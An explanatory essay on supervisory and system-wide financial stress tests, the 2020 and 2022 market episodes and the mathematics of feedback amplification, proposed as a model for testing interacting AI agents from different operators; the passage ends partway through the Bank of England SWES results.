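# System-Wide Stress Tests in Finance as a Model for Testing Interacting AI Agents

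## Supervisory stress tests and the limits of testing one firm at a time

A stress test estimates how a financial institution or a whole financial system would fare under a severe but plausible hypothetical shock. Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, central banks and other regulators have regularly used stress tests to supervise large banks. Supervisors usually model each bank's performance in a hypothetical recession and check whether it would have enough capital left at the end. In 2023, the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, began a broader exercise that applied one shared shock to banks, pension funds, insurers and other participants and examined, among other things, how they reacted to one another. AI systems that act for different companies and interact in the course of their work now pose a similar problem, and financial regulators' experience provides a well-documented precedent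 for testing them together.

### The steps of a bank stress test

Bank stress tests focus on capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and doesn't have to be repaid. The rest comes from deposits and borrowing. When a borrower defaults, the loss reduces capital first, which protects depositors and other lenders until the capital runs out. Regulators usually express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond.

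The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which US supervisors ran between February and May 2009, made the method famous. The congressional audit office, GAO, traces it to the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's bank rescue fund, because supervisors needed to know which of the 19 largest bank holding companies had too little capital for a severe downturn. Those 19 held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives the results in enough detail to follow the whole test.

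The supervisors first wrote two scenarios, both running to the end of 2010. The baseline followed the consensus forecast of the time, and the "more adverse" scenario assumed a deeper and longer recession. They then took each bank's balance sheet as it stood at the end of 2008. Together the 19 banks had about $412 billion of common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, against some $7.8 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of roughly 5.3 per cent.

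The supervisors then gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan. On credit cards, for instance, the range was 12 to 17 per cent over two years in the baseline and 18 to 20 per cent in the more adverse case. Each bank estimated its own losses and could depart from the range if it had evidence that its borrowers were different. The supervisors checked these estimates against their own benchmarks and set the final figures, which totalled about $600 billion for the group. Projected loan losses alone were 9.1 per cent of all loans, a higher two-year rate than US banks had suffered in the 1930s.

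A bank in a recession still earns money, and those earnings absorb part of its losses. The supervisors estimated these earnings at $363 billion after additions to loan-loss reserves. The remaining $236 billion or so of losses, before some accounting adjustments, would have to come out of capital.

To pass, a bank needed enough capital left at the end of 2010 to keep common equity above 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 capital, a broader class that also includes some preferred shares, above 6 per cent. Nine banks met both requirements. The other ten fell short by a combined $185 billion, almost all of it in common equity. The surplus at the nine did not reduce that figure, since one bank's spare capital does not protect another bank's depositors.

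By the time the results came out, asset sales, conversions of other securities into common equity and better earnings than the supervisors had assumed had reduced the capital the banks still needed to $75 billion. Banks with a shortfall had 30 days to produce a plan and until early November to carry it out, and the US Treasury was prepared to provide capital to those that could not raise it privately at once. Supervisors normally keep examination findings confidential, but they published each bank's figures because they thought that uncertainty about the banks was itself doing harm.

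Today's tests follow the same sequence. For the 2026 US test, supervisors devised a scenario of global recession in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks. Their combined common equity ratio fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, against a required minimum of 4.5 per cent. Banks no longer make the first estimate for this test. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains in its background notes that it runs its own models on data that the banks supply. The results would normally help to set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital on top of the minimum, but the Board voted in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. At the end of September the Federal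 Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

The Bank of England now plans to run its full stress test, in which the banks participate, every other year rather than annually, and may run less burdensome desk-based tests in between (*Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*). The latest full test was in 2025, so none is due in 2026. The 2025 scenario combined a global supply shock with deep recession and a UK base rate of 8 per cent (Tuahene, 2025, *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet*). The seven participating lenders provide 75 per cent of lending to the UK real economy. The Bank told none of them to strengthen its capital (MLex, 2025, *UK's largest banks found resilient to shocks in latest stress test*).

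### What a test of single firms holds fixed

All of these are single-firm tests. Each examines one institution at a time and takes the behaviour of everyone else as given, even when the exercise includes 32 banks. The Bank of England calls its bank tests "concurrent", meaning that several banks face the same adverse scenario simultaneously, but seven lenders can go through the same scenario in the same month without affecting one another's results.

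In the 2026 US scenario, share prices fall by 58 per cent whatever the 32 banks do, because supervisors set the path of prices. In a real crisis, if all the banks responded to their losses by selling shares and corporate bonds, prices would fall further and the banks would lose more. The scenario treats the failure of another firm in a similar way. Under rules that the Federal Reserve (2026) set out in February, banks with large trading or custody businesses must assume that their largest counterparty (the firm on the other side of their contracts) unexpectedly defaults. The default enters the calculation as a loss, and nobody has to work out why the counterparty failed, whom else it owed, or how its other creditors reacted.

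The people who design these tests know about this limitation. In its 2009 paper, the Federal Reserve warned that supervisors had held other factors constant for the exercise, and that any of them could change materially. Testing this way is also defensible, because banks with plenty of capital are less likely to fail and so less likely to start a chain of failures, and supervisors can write a harsher scenario to allow for knock-on effects. But they need to know how much harsher to make it. That depends on the size of the knock-on effects, which a test can't measure if it holds firms' responses to one another fixed.

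Whether a firm survives is therefore a separate question from whether the financial system keeps working. The system is working if a pension fund can still sell a government bond at close to the last price, and companies and households can still borrow. A badly run fund can collapse without much harm to anyone except its investors. Banks can also all get through a crisis with their capital intact because they stopped lending and buying bonds, which damages the markets that depend on them.

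The two kinds of exercise have different stated aims. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech given days after the results, Bernanke (2009), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described the objective as making sure that the 19 institutions had the financial strength to absorb losses. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise examined markets and the behaviour that connects them, and the Bank (2024) stated when introducing the results that it was not testing the resilience of individual participants. It also pointed out that traditional tests typically cover a single sector. A test that covers only banks leaves out the non-banks that hold and trade securities, such as pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and investment funds, which make up much of the financial system in the UK and elsewhere.

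A capital test also follows a bank over two years or more, and it mainly tests whether the bank is solvent, meaning that what it owns is worth more than what it owes. A solvent firm can still lack the cash to make a payment due this afternoon. This is a liquidity problem, and it can develop in days. Both episodes that the Bank of England gives as its reasons for looking beyond individual banks were liquidity problems.

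### The dash for cash, March 2020

In the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in a scare. In the second week of March 2020, many of them began selling government bonds too, including US Treasuries and UK gilts. They wanted cash, in large part to meet margin calls.

Many investors hold derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a bond price or an interest rate. Often a clearing house called a central counterparty becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that neither has to worry about the other's failure. It protects itself by collecting margin from both sides. After a price move, the side that lost pays variation margin, typically every day and in cash. Both sides also deposit initial margin against possible future moves, and the central counterparty raises it when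 prices become more volatile. In March 2020 prices moved a long way and became more volatile, so firms faced larger calls for both kinds of margin.

A firm facing a margin call can take cash out of a money market fund, which invests in short-term debt and lets investors withdraw at very short notice. Many firms did, and the funds then had to find cash of their own. A firm can also borrow through repo, selling a bond for cash and agreeing to buy it back soon afterwards, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in substance a short loan secured on the bond, and the lender is often a bank. Some hedge funds had used repo to build very large holdings of US Treasuries with little money of their own. When those holdings brought losses and margin calls, the hedge funds reduced them, which added to the sales.

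Most of these sales went through banks acting as market makers. A market maker quotes prices at which it will buy or sell, and buys a bond from a customer before it has found another buyer. In the meantime it has to finance the bond and bear the risk that the price falls, so every bank limits how much it will hold. In March 2020 the volume of sales exceeded what the banks were willing to buy, and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened sharply, even for the safest bonds.

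Central banks ended the episode by buying bonds themselves. The Bank of England announced £200 billion of bond purchases on 19 March, most of them gilts, and the Federal Reserve bought Treasuries on a far larger scale. No large bank failed. The capital that banks had built up since 2009 probably helped prevent this, but it had not been enough to keep the government bond markets working.

### The gilt crisis, September 2022

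The second episode began with pension schemes, even though their finances were improving on paper at the time.

A traditional UK pension scheme promises to pay its members an income for decades. When long-term interest rates fall, the scheme needs more money today to keep those promises, and when rates rise it needs less. Many schemes protect themselves against these changes with liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. An LDI fund holds long-dated gilts, or derivatives that behave like them, because their value moves with the value of the pension promises. It also uses borrowing or derivatives to cover more of the promises than it could with its own money alone, so the scheme can invest the rest of its money elsewhere.

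Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts, half bought with the schemes' money and half with repo. (The figures are invented, and real funds varied.) Interest rates rise, and the gilts lose a fifth of their value. The fund now has £80 of gilts and still owes £50, so the schemes' stake has shrunk from £50 to £30 and is now well below the debt. To make debt and stake equal again, the fund can sell £20 of gilts and use the proceeds to repay debt. Or it can ask the schemes for £10 of new money and repay debt with that. The second option avoids selling gilts, but it works only if the schemes can find the cash in time.

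On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the yield on 30-year gilts, the annual return to a buyer at the current price, rose by more than a percentage point within days. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and on a 30-year bond even a one-point rise means a heavy loss. LDI funds faced margin calls and demands for more collateral on their repo at the same time. Many pension schemes could not provide new money that fast, particularly the smaller ones that shared a pooled fund with dozens of others. The funds therefore sold gilts into a market already short of buyers, which pushed prices down further and triggered more calls.

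The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September and bought long-dated gilts until 14 October, spending about £19 billion.

A bank stress test could not have found this weakness, because the sellers were not banks. A test of one LDI fund might have missed it too. It could have correctly shown that the fund would meet its margin calls after a large rise in yields by selling some of its gilts at the price in the scenario. But the fund's own books contain no information about whether it could still do so when the other LDI funds were selling the same gilts in the same week.

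### AI agents of different operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as placing orders or sending messages. For example, a pension fund might tell an agent to keep enough cash for margin calls, and the agent would then watch prices, ask banks for repo quotes and sell bonds. A chatbot that only explains what a gilt is would not be an agent. The operator is the organisation that deploys agents and sets their instructions, tools and limits, here the pension fund. It need not be the developer, the company that trained the underlying model, and many operators may build their agents on one developer's model. An agent ecosystem consists of agents from several operators that trade, negotiate, exchange information or depend on the same services. Such ecosystems also exist outside finance, for example when agents that buy supplies for one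 company deal with the sales agents of another.

Financial authorities have begun to treat the risks from interacting AI agents as their responsibility. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, identifies difficulties in controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and warns that common technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. The committee behind the report considered what might happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The rules for this are still limited. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, acknowledged in June that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (teiss, *Bank of England sees growing risks to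 financial stability from AI*).

Developers test their models before release, and a careful operator tests its agents before it lets them handle money or make commitments. These single-operator tests have the same limit as a stress test of one bank. The pension fund in the example can check that its agent stays within its instructions when repo lenders tighten their terms, but it has to assume how the lenders will behave. If the lenders also use agents, neither side can see the instructions or limits of the other's agents.

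Some work on interaction is already under way. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations focused on herding, in which many participants act alike at the same time. It was also working with authorities abroad on how AI agents might affect trading. But a simulation's accuracy depends on how well it represents the agents, and the operators hold most of the information needed to do that. Operators and developers test their own agents, which leaves open who should test the interactions between them, and whether a public authority could do so by bringing the operators into one exercise, as the Bank of England did with some 50 financial firms.

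## How safe individual responses combine into a larger shock

When a fund sells bonds to stay within its borrowing limit, it makes itself safer. But the sale also lowers the price of bonds that other funds hold, and those funds may then have to sell too. Amplification is the part of the final damage caused by these reactions rather than by the initial shock. Its strength depends on the feedback gain, the size of the next round of damage divided by the size of the round that caused it. If a 2 per cent fall in prices leads to sales that push prices down by another 1 per cent, the gain is 0.5.

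### Forced sales by one fund and by ten

In an example with invented figures, a fund holds £100 million of bonds and has borrowed £80 million to buy them. Its equity is £20 million, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 5, which is also the most its lenders allow. Bond prices then fall by 2 per cent. The bonds are now worth £98 million and the debt is still £80 million, so equity falls to £18 million and leverage rises to 5.44. With £18 million of equity, the fund can hold at most £90 million of bonds, so it sells £8 million of them and uses the proceeds to repay debt.

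A fund that holds assets A and is at its leverage cap L must sell A(L−1)d of them after prices fall by a fraction d. The fall reduces the fund's equity by Ad. Each pound of equity supports L pounds of assets, so the most the fund may hold drops by LAd. The lower price has already reduced the value of its holdings by Ad, and it must sell the rest. The LDI fund described earlier had £100 of gilts and leverage of 2, so it had to sell £20 of gilts after prices fell by a fifth.

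*Models of Financial Stability and Their Application in Stress Tests* (Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues, 2018) gives an equivalent form of the rule, in which the amount sold equals the excess leverage multiplied by the remaining equity. This version also covers a fund below its cap, which sells nothing. If the fund in the example had started with £25 million of equity, its leverage would have risen only from 4 to 4.26, and it could have kept all its bonds.

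Suppose that every £1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.02 per cent, and call this price impact k. The fund's £8 million of sales then lowers the price by another 0.16 per cent, which forces it to sell more and lowers the price again. The ratio of each fall to the one before is the gain, g = k × A(L−1), which here is 0.0002 × 400, or 0.08. If g is below 1, an initial shock s leads to a total fall of s/(1−g). The initial 2 per cent fall therefore grows to 2/0.92, or 2.17 per cent.

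If several funds hold the same bonds, each responds to the whole fall in price, including the part caused by other funds' sales. The gain is then k times the sum of A(L−1) over all the funds. Five identical funds have a gain of 0.4 and produce a total fall of 3.3 per cent. Ten have a gain of 0.8 and produce a fall of 10 per cent, of which 8 percentage points are amplification. In both cases, a fund testing itself alone still finds a fall of 2 per cent if it takes the price as given, or 2.17 per cent if it counts the effect of its own sales.

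The gain depends on the total of A(L−1) across all firms, not on how many firms share it. A single fund with £1 billion of bonds and the same leverage would also have a gain of 0.8, and it could calculate this from its own sales. If ten firms with that leverage split the bonds, the gain is still 0.8, but none of them can calculate it from its own sales alone.

As g approaches 1, each round becomes almost as large as the last and the total climbs steeply. With twelve funds, g is 0.96 and the formula gives a fall of 50 per cent. Small errors in the inputs also change the result much more. If the true price impact were 0.022 per cent instead of 0.02, the fall with ten funds would be 16.7 per cent instead of 10. Once g reaches 1, the rounds stop shrinking and the formula no longer applies. In a real market the sales end when the funds run out of bonds, or when other buyers or a central bank step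 in.

The formula is linear and does not account for funds having less left to sell after each round. The figures in the last column of the table correct for this by using every fund's updated holdings after each sale.

| Number of funds | Feedback gain at the start | Total fall, s/(1−g) | Total fall with shrinking holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.17% | 2.17% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
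| 10 | 0.80 | 10% | about 6.5% |
| 12 | 0.96 | 50% | about 9% |

The correction hardly matters when the gain is low, but it removes most of the predicted fall when the gain is close to 1. However, both calculations can underestimate the fall because they keep k constant. Banks that make markets become less willing to buy as their holdings approach their limits, so each further sale can lower the price by more.

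Even on the corrected figures, each of the ten funds loses much more than it would expect. A fund on its own would lose about 11 per cent of its equity and sell less than £9 million of bonds. As one of ten, it loses about 29 per cent and sells about £23 million. It never fails, and after each round of sales it is back within its cap.

### How losses pass from firm to firm

The funds in the example affect one another only through a price, but firms are also connected by the money they owe each other. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, Eisenberg and Noe (2001) modeled firms that settle all their debts at the same time. Each firm pays what it owes or, if it can't, everything it has, including what its own debtors pay it. Each firm's payment therefore depends on the others', and Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists. A 2022 paper with the same main title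 proved that this set is always unique.

Suppose firm X owes £100 to firm Y, which owes £100 to firm Z. X has £100 and loses £40 of it, so it can pay Y only £60. Y has £30 of its own, so it can pay Z only £90. Y has lost £30 and Z has lost £10, which add up to the original £40 loss. In this model, direct exposures determine who bears a loss but don't increase it. Aymanns and colleagues note that the total can grow if bankruptcy itself is costly, which Eisenberg and Noe left out.

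*Liquidity risk and contagion* (Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin, 2005) added a market price to this network of debts. Banks in the model must keep equity above a minimum share of assets, and they value those assets at current prices. A bank that falls below the minimum sells assets, which lowers their price, and every other bank that holds the same assets has to write down their value. Some of those banks then fall below the minimum too.

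In a simulation of ten identical banks, one failed with just enough assets to cover its debts, so its creditors lost nothing at first. At fixed prices, none of the other nine failed. When sales could move prices, the outcome depended on how much the banks held in liquid assets, which they could sell without lowering the price. The other nine generally survived when they held plenty of these assets, but tended to fail all together when they held few, because they were identical.

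In the same paper's second simulation, unlike in the first, the failed bank's creditors suffered a loss. If the bank had borrowed from only one other bank, that bank failed and the contagion stayed small. If it had borrowed from two, three or four, none of them failed in the first round, because each bore only part of the loss. But they all sold assets to restore their capital ratios, as their regulator required, and the price fell further than it had with one creditor. More banks failed in the end. With five or more creditors, each bank's loss was small enough to cover by selling only liquid assets, and prices held. Cifuentes and colleagues do not conclude that capital rules are harmful, because they did not model how such rules discourage banks from taking too much risk beforehand.

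Banks that have never lent to one another can still pass on losses if they own the same assets. *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015) models how losses spread through these common holdings. A bank that suffers a loss sells assets to return to its usual leverage, and if there are few potential buyers, the price falls for every other owner. In the paper's 2011 draft, the bank sells part of everything it owns, so a loss on Greek government bonds can lower the price of mortgages or company loans and hurt a bank that never owned a Greek bond.

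The draft applies the model to the 90 banks in the 2011 European stress test, assuming that the government debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half its value. It ranks the banks by their direct losses and again by their losses from other banks' sales. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.14, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A supervisor who looked only at direct losses would have had little idea which banks would lose the most when others sold.

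The estimated losses are less reliable than the ranking. In the model, just one round of sales wiped out 285 per cent of the banks' combined equity. That figure depends on the assumptions that sales have the same price impact for every type of asset and that banks raise no new capital. Greenwood and colleagues also compared their measure of indirect exposure with changes in bank share prices between the end of 2009 and September 2011. Shares in banks with more indirect exposure tended to fall further, but the measure alone accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation among banks.

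Stress can also spread from lenders to borrowers when funding is withdrawn. If a lender short of cash declines to renew a short-term loan, the borrower has to repay it by selling assets or calling in its own loans. In illustrative simulations, Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues found that one bank's defensive steps could cause funding problems at others, and that these feedbacks could markedly amplify distress.

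A lender may even withdraw from a sound borrower because it expects other lenders to do so, as depositors do in a bank run. Modelling this requires assumptions about what each lender expects of the rest, and balance sheets don't contain that information. Aymanns and colleagues think this difficulty may explain why researchers have studied funding much less than debts and common holdings. They also stress that the mechanisms reinforce one another. In one study they review, which used data on Austrian banks, adding common holdings to direct exposures could make chains of failures orders of magnitude larger.

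### Correlated decisions

Participants can also disturb a market without reacting to one another, if enough of them act alike. For example, 1,000 funds might each decide every morning either to buy or to sell £1 million of bonds, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the trades cancel out, and the difference between purchases and sales is typically about £32 million. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is 0.3, the difference is typically about £550 million.

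In general, if N decisions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(r + (1−r)/N). This comes from adding the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances of rσ² each, then dividing by N². With N = 1,000, increasing r from 0 to 0.3 raises the variance of the average from 0.001σ² to about 0.3σ². The standard deviation, which measures a typical swing, rises about 17-fold.

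Adding participants does not solve the problem, because only the second term shrinks as N grows. With r at 0.3, a million funds would be barely steadier on average than a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the typical swing among 1,000 funds, and nobody would notice a correlation that weak by comparing two funds.

Correlated behaviour, or herding, can arise because participants use the same models, data, rules or signals. Researchers have begun to test how similarly AI agents from different operators behave. Herding can supply the initial shock s, and the feedback gain then determines how far that shock grows.

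Similar holdings can sometimes reduce the damage, however. Greenwood and colleagues compared two banks that each owned a different asset with two banks that each owned half of both. If the asset that is harder to sell suffers the larger loss, the banks with identical holdings do less damage, because they spread their sales over both assets and so sell less of the hard-to-sell one. This result applies to similar holdings and doesn't show that it is safe for a thousand funds to all decide to sell on the same morning.

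### Buyers who steady the market

Some reactions reduce a shock instead of amplifying it. An insurer with no debts, for example, may see a lower bond price as a bargain and buy. Such purchases enter the feedback gain with a minus sign. In the ten-fund example, the funds sell £40 million of bonds for every 1 per cent fall in price. If other investors buy £20 million for every 1 per cent, net sales halve, the gain drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the linear formula gives a total fall of 3.3 per cent instead of 10. If the buyers want more than the funds are selling, the gain becomes negative and the final fall is smaller than the initial shock.

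An exercise that included only the likely sellers would therefore exaggerate the danger. Counting the same buyers twice would be equally wrong. The price impact k already reflects how far the price must drop to attract the usual buyers, so only additional purchases should reduce the gain.

Those purchases depend on the buyers' own finances. Aymanns and colleagues describe a model in which funds borrow to buy an asset whenever it is cheap. While they have room to borrow, their purchases steady the price. Once a fund reaches its leverage limit, a further fall in the price makes it sell instead. A single fund at its limit can start a spiral in which more cautious funds also end up selling. Funds that would appear stabilizing in a test with a small shock could therefore make a large shock worse, so a reassuring result from a mild scenario may not hold in a severe one.

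In the research that Aymanns and colleagues review, the system is also more stable when firms can return to their leverage limits gradually, plausibly because this gives slower buyers time to arrive. In September 2022, the LDI funds did not have time to adjust gradually.

Buyers may step in when prices fall, so a test must include them and not assume that selling will amplify the shock. But they can be relied on only if they have cash or can still borrow in the scenario, and can buy before the sellers have to sell.

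### Reactions without prices

Some of this mathematics applies only to finance. The sale rule A(L−1)d requires a balance sheet and a limit on borrowing, and k requires a market price. Eisenberg and Noe's model requires debts, and its losses add up to the original shock because one firm's debt is another firm's asset.

The formula s/(1−g) has no such requirements and applies, at least roughly, wherever participants react to a shared condition and their reactions change that condition in proportion. Suppose 200 AI agents from different companies use the same online service and resend their requests when it is slow. For each extra second of delay, each agent sends half an extra request on average, and each extra request adds 0.008 seconds of delay. The gain is 200 × 0.5 × 0.008, or 0.8, the same as for the ten funds, so an initial delay of two seconds grows to ten. An operator that tested one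 agent alone would find that its resent requests add less than a hundredth of a second to the same initial delay.

The correlation formula is even more general. It only requires decisions that can be expressed as numbers, such as how much to buy or how many requests to send, and it holds whether or not the participants react to anything.

Responses can be easier to predict in finance than among AI agents. If a fund is at its leverage cap and can't raise new equity, anyone with its balance sheet can calculate roughly how much it will sell. There is no comparable rule for calculating how many requests an AI agent will resend, or what terms it will accept, when a supplier stops answering, so someone has to observe its behaviour or ask the people who know how it works.

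Averages are a poor substitute for this information, even among funds. Suppose five of the ten funds are at their cap of 5 and the other five have a leverage of 3. Their combined leverage is 3.75, and one large fund with that leverage would sell nothing after a 2 per cent fall in prices, but the five funds at the cap would sell £8 million each. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report for the G7 by staff at Banque de France and the Bank of England, warns that models with averaged participants tend to understate feedback for this reason. This is one reason to ask firms directly what they would do.

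## The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario

In June 2023, nine months after the gilt crisis, the Bank of England launched the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) to find out how financial firms would react to one another in a market shock. It published the results on 29 November 2024. Central banks had previously studied whole financial systems mostly with their own models, without asking the firms. For the SWES, the Bank of England gave about 50 firms of different kinds the same scenario of two weeks of market turmoil and compared what they said they would do. It then made the scenario worse based on their answers and asked them again. The Bank describes the SWES as the first exercise of its kind in the world.

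### The participants

The Bank concentrated on the markets for gilts, gilt repo, sterling corporate bonds, and the derivatives that investors use to take or offset the same risks. It chose the participating firms with its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, and two other regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and The Pensions Regulator. They looked for firms that were active in these markets and differed in business models and investment strategies. The group included large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties. Many asset managers answered separately for different types of fund.

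Thousands of firms and funds trade in these markets, but a few dozen do much of the business. Participants in the exercise accounted for over 60 per cent of gilt turnover in 2023. The participating banks carried out about 74 per cent of all banks' gilt repo activity in the year to October 2023, and the Bank of England estimates that the participants covered over 90 per cent of leveraged LDI funds. The group leaned towards large firms, and the Bank acknowledges that the exercise may have captured the behaviour of smaller ones less well. Bank staff also talked to about 20 firms outside the exercise, including rating agencies, non-bank trading firms, and consultants who advise pension funds.

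### Ten days of falling prices

The scenario covers ten business days. Geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate, and prices move sharply around the world. Gilt yields rise by 115 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), slightly less than in the 2022 crisis. The spread on sterling corporate bonds, which is the extra yield investors demand to lend to companies instead of the government, widens by 130 basis points, roughly as much as in March 2020. Investors had seen each of these moves before, but not both at once. Share prices fall by less than in the worst episodes on record.

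Most of the market moves in the scenario come in the first three days, according to the Bank of England's *Launch of the scenario phase of the system-wide exploratory scenario* (2023). On the first day, ten-year gilt yields rise faster than at any time since 2001. This speed rules out some sources of cash. For example, an investor who has to meet a margin call the next day can't use money held in a fund that pays out only at the end of the quarter.

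Participants received daily paths for about 40 market variables and an accompanying narrative. During the two weeks, a mid-sized hedge fund from outside the exercise defaults, so every lender examines its other clients more closely. Rating agencies downgrade the UK and several other countries by one notch. Sovereign wealth funds unexpectedly announce that they will hold less government debt, which helps explain why government bond prices fall in a crisis, when investors would usually buy the bonds. By the tenth day prices have not recovered, and a long recession looks possible. Bank staff wanted this uncertainty because a firm that doesn't know how bad things will get may sell as a precaution, long before it has to.

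Participants also had to assume that no authority would take extraordinary measures, such as the bond purchases that ended the crises of 2020 and 2022. The Bank's ordinary lending to banks stayed open, and the participating banks said they would draw £20 billion from it over the two weeks.

So far, all this resembles a test of single firms, with price paths that Bank staff fixed in advance.

### From separate answers to one market

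Before writing the scenario, the Bank collected information on what the participants owned and owed and how much they would gain or lose if prices moved. It also asked for each firm's liquidity waterfall, an ordered list of the steps it would take to raise cash. A pension scheme might first use its bank deposits, then withdraw from a money market fund, then sell corporate bonds. Bank staff used this information to build a model of how different shocks would affect the firms, which helped them decide how severe to make the scenario. They later used the model to check whether the firms' answers were plausible.

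The first round of the scenario began in November 2023, with answers due in January 2024. All participants started from their actual balance sheets on 31 October 2023. The non-banks worked out how the scenario would affect them day by day, how they would respond and why. The banks estimated how many bonds they would buy from clients who wanted to sell, and said for each participating client whether they would renew its repo loans or lend it more. All participants estimated the margin they would pay to and receive from each other.

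Staff first reviewed each firm's answers and queried anything that looked wrong. They then compared answers from the two sides of the same relationship. For instance, if a fund plans to borrow £100 million through repo, at least one bank has to be willing to lend it. Many plans passed this check, but staff found large discrepancies over repo and initial margin.

Finally, staff added up the firms' answers and scaled them to represent whole sectors and markets, so the headline figures rest partly on the Bank's inferences about firms that did not take part. Staff could not multiply by a fixed number, because those firms were smaller on average and might act differently. Pension schemes outside the exercise were the hardest to account for. To estimate how they would respond to an LDI fund's request for money, the Bank used data from The Pensions Regulator, information from LDI managers and conversations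 with the industry.

In the second round, during the spring and summer of 2024, the Bank and the other regulators met the participants and told them what their combined answers implied. They also changed the scenario so that it partly reflected the participants' own reactions. Corporate bond spreads widened further, and repo and the derivatives that banks and investors use for hedging became harder to get. Participants then reconsidered their purchases and sales.

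The Bank also used the second round for sensitivity tests, in which it varied one assumption to see how much the result depended on it. For example, it asked the banks which clients they would drop if they had to cut their gilt repo lending by 15 per cent. Some of these tests were as informative as the main scenario.

### How non-banks met £94 billion of margin calls

In the scenario, non-banks face about £94 billion of margin calls, of which £81 billion falls on LDI funds and pension schemes, £11 billion on insurers and about £2 billion on hedge funds. Withdrawals by fund investors add roughly £7 billion to the total need for liquidity. Variation margin makes up about 85 per cent of that total, initial margin 8 per cent and withdrawals 7 per cent. The initial margin figure is probably too high, because the Bank of England used the firms' own estimates, which were mostly well above those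 of the central counterparties.

The non-banks covered about £80 billion of the need by pledging assets, mostly gilts, without selling anything. They withdrew another £9 billion from money market funds and borrowed £6 billion through repo. The cash they already held covered only £3 billion.

In earlier episodes, firms had to meet more of their margin calls in cash. Many insurers have since negotiated agreements that let them pledge corporate bonds to their banks, and in the exercise insurers met about 30 per cent of their calls this way. Regulators tightened their guidance for LDI funds after the 2022 crisis, and the funds now hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of around 250 basis points. The funds also use much less leverage, and the pension promises that LDI strategies cover fell from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to about £600 billion two years later.

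Pledging bonds has drawbacks too. If their price drops, the firm has to pledge more, and two firms may disagree about which bonds are acceptable. But in the first days of a shock, pledging bonds avoids a large volume of sales. A separate test of each LDI fund could have stopped at this point and concluded that the funds receive very large margin calls and meet them comfortably.

The sales start when LDI managers refill their buffers. A rise in yields of 115 basis points uses up only part of a buffer designed for 250, but managers want to get back quickly to a comfortable distance above the level regulators expect. The Bank estimates that they would ask pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Schemes are very keen to pay, because if the money doesn't arrive within about a week, the fund reduces their protection against changes in interest rates. In most cases the manager raises the money by selling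 assets the scheme has approved in advance, with little regard for price.

Smaller schemes that share a pooled LDI fund mostly pay with cash or withdrawals from money market funds. Larger schemes with their own portfolios are more likely to withdraw from corporate bond funds or from funds that hold asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans such as mortgages and car loans. The corporate bond funds then have to sell about £7 billion of assets to meet these withdrawals, perhaps half of it in sterling markets. Pressure that began with gilt yields has therefore spread to the corporate bond market, even though each firm responded sensibly.

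### The gilt market held, narrowly

Non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts in the scenario. In the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis, LDI funds and pension schemes alone sold about £38 billion, although yields rose only slightly more than in the scenario. Some sellers in the exercise were pension schemes raising money for their LDI funds. The others were open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw at short notice. These funds sold gilts to pay out investors or adjust their portfolios.

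Banks bought £2.2 billion of the gilts for their own trading and hedging, and hedge funds bought £0.9 billion. Banks acting as market makers bought most of the rest. The Bank of England had asked these banks how much they would buy from clients before widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The sales used up 70 per cent of that amount. Gilt prices stabilized after the initial fall.

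According to the Bank of England, a further £0.5 billion of sales would have used up the remaining 30 per cent if the gilts had more than 15 years to run. Market makers are willing to hold fewer of these because their prices move the most when interest rates change. The banks' purchases for their own account also depended partly on what they happened to hold at the start. With different holdings, they probably would not have made these purchases, and the same sales would then have exceeded what the market makers would take.

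Hedging mattered even more. A bank that buys a gilt from a client usually protects itself against a fall in price with a derivative, for instance by selling gilt futures. In the main scenario these derivatives markets deteriorated moderately, and sales amounted to 70 per cent of what the banks would buy. In a sensitivity test with a severe deterioration, the same sales amounted to 130 per cent, because the amount the banks would buy fell by almost half. The Bank of England found that even a much wider gap between buying and selling prices would not have brought that amount back above its level in the main scenario.

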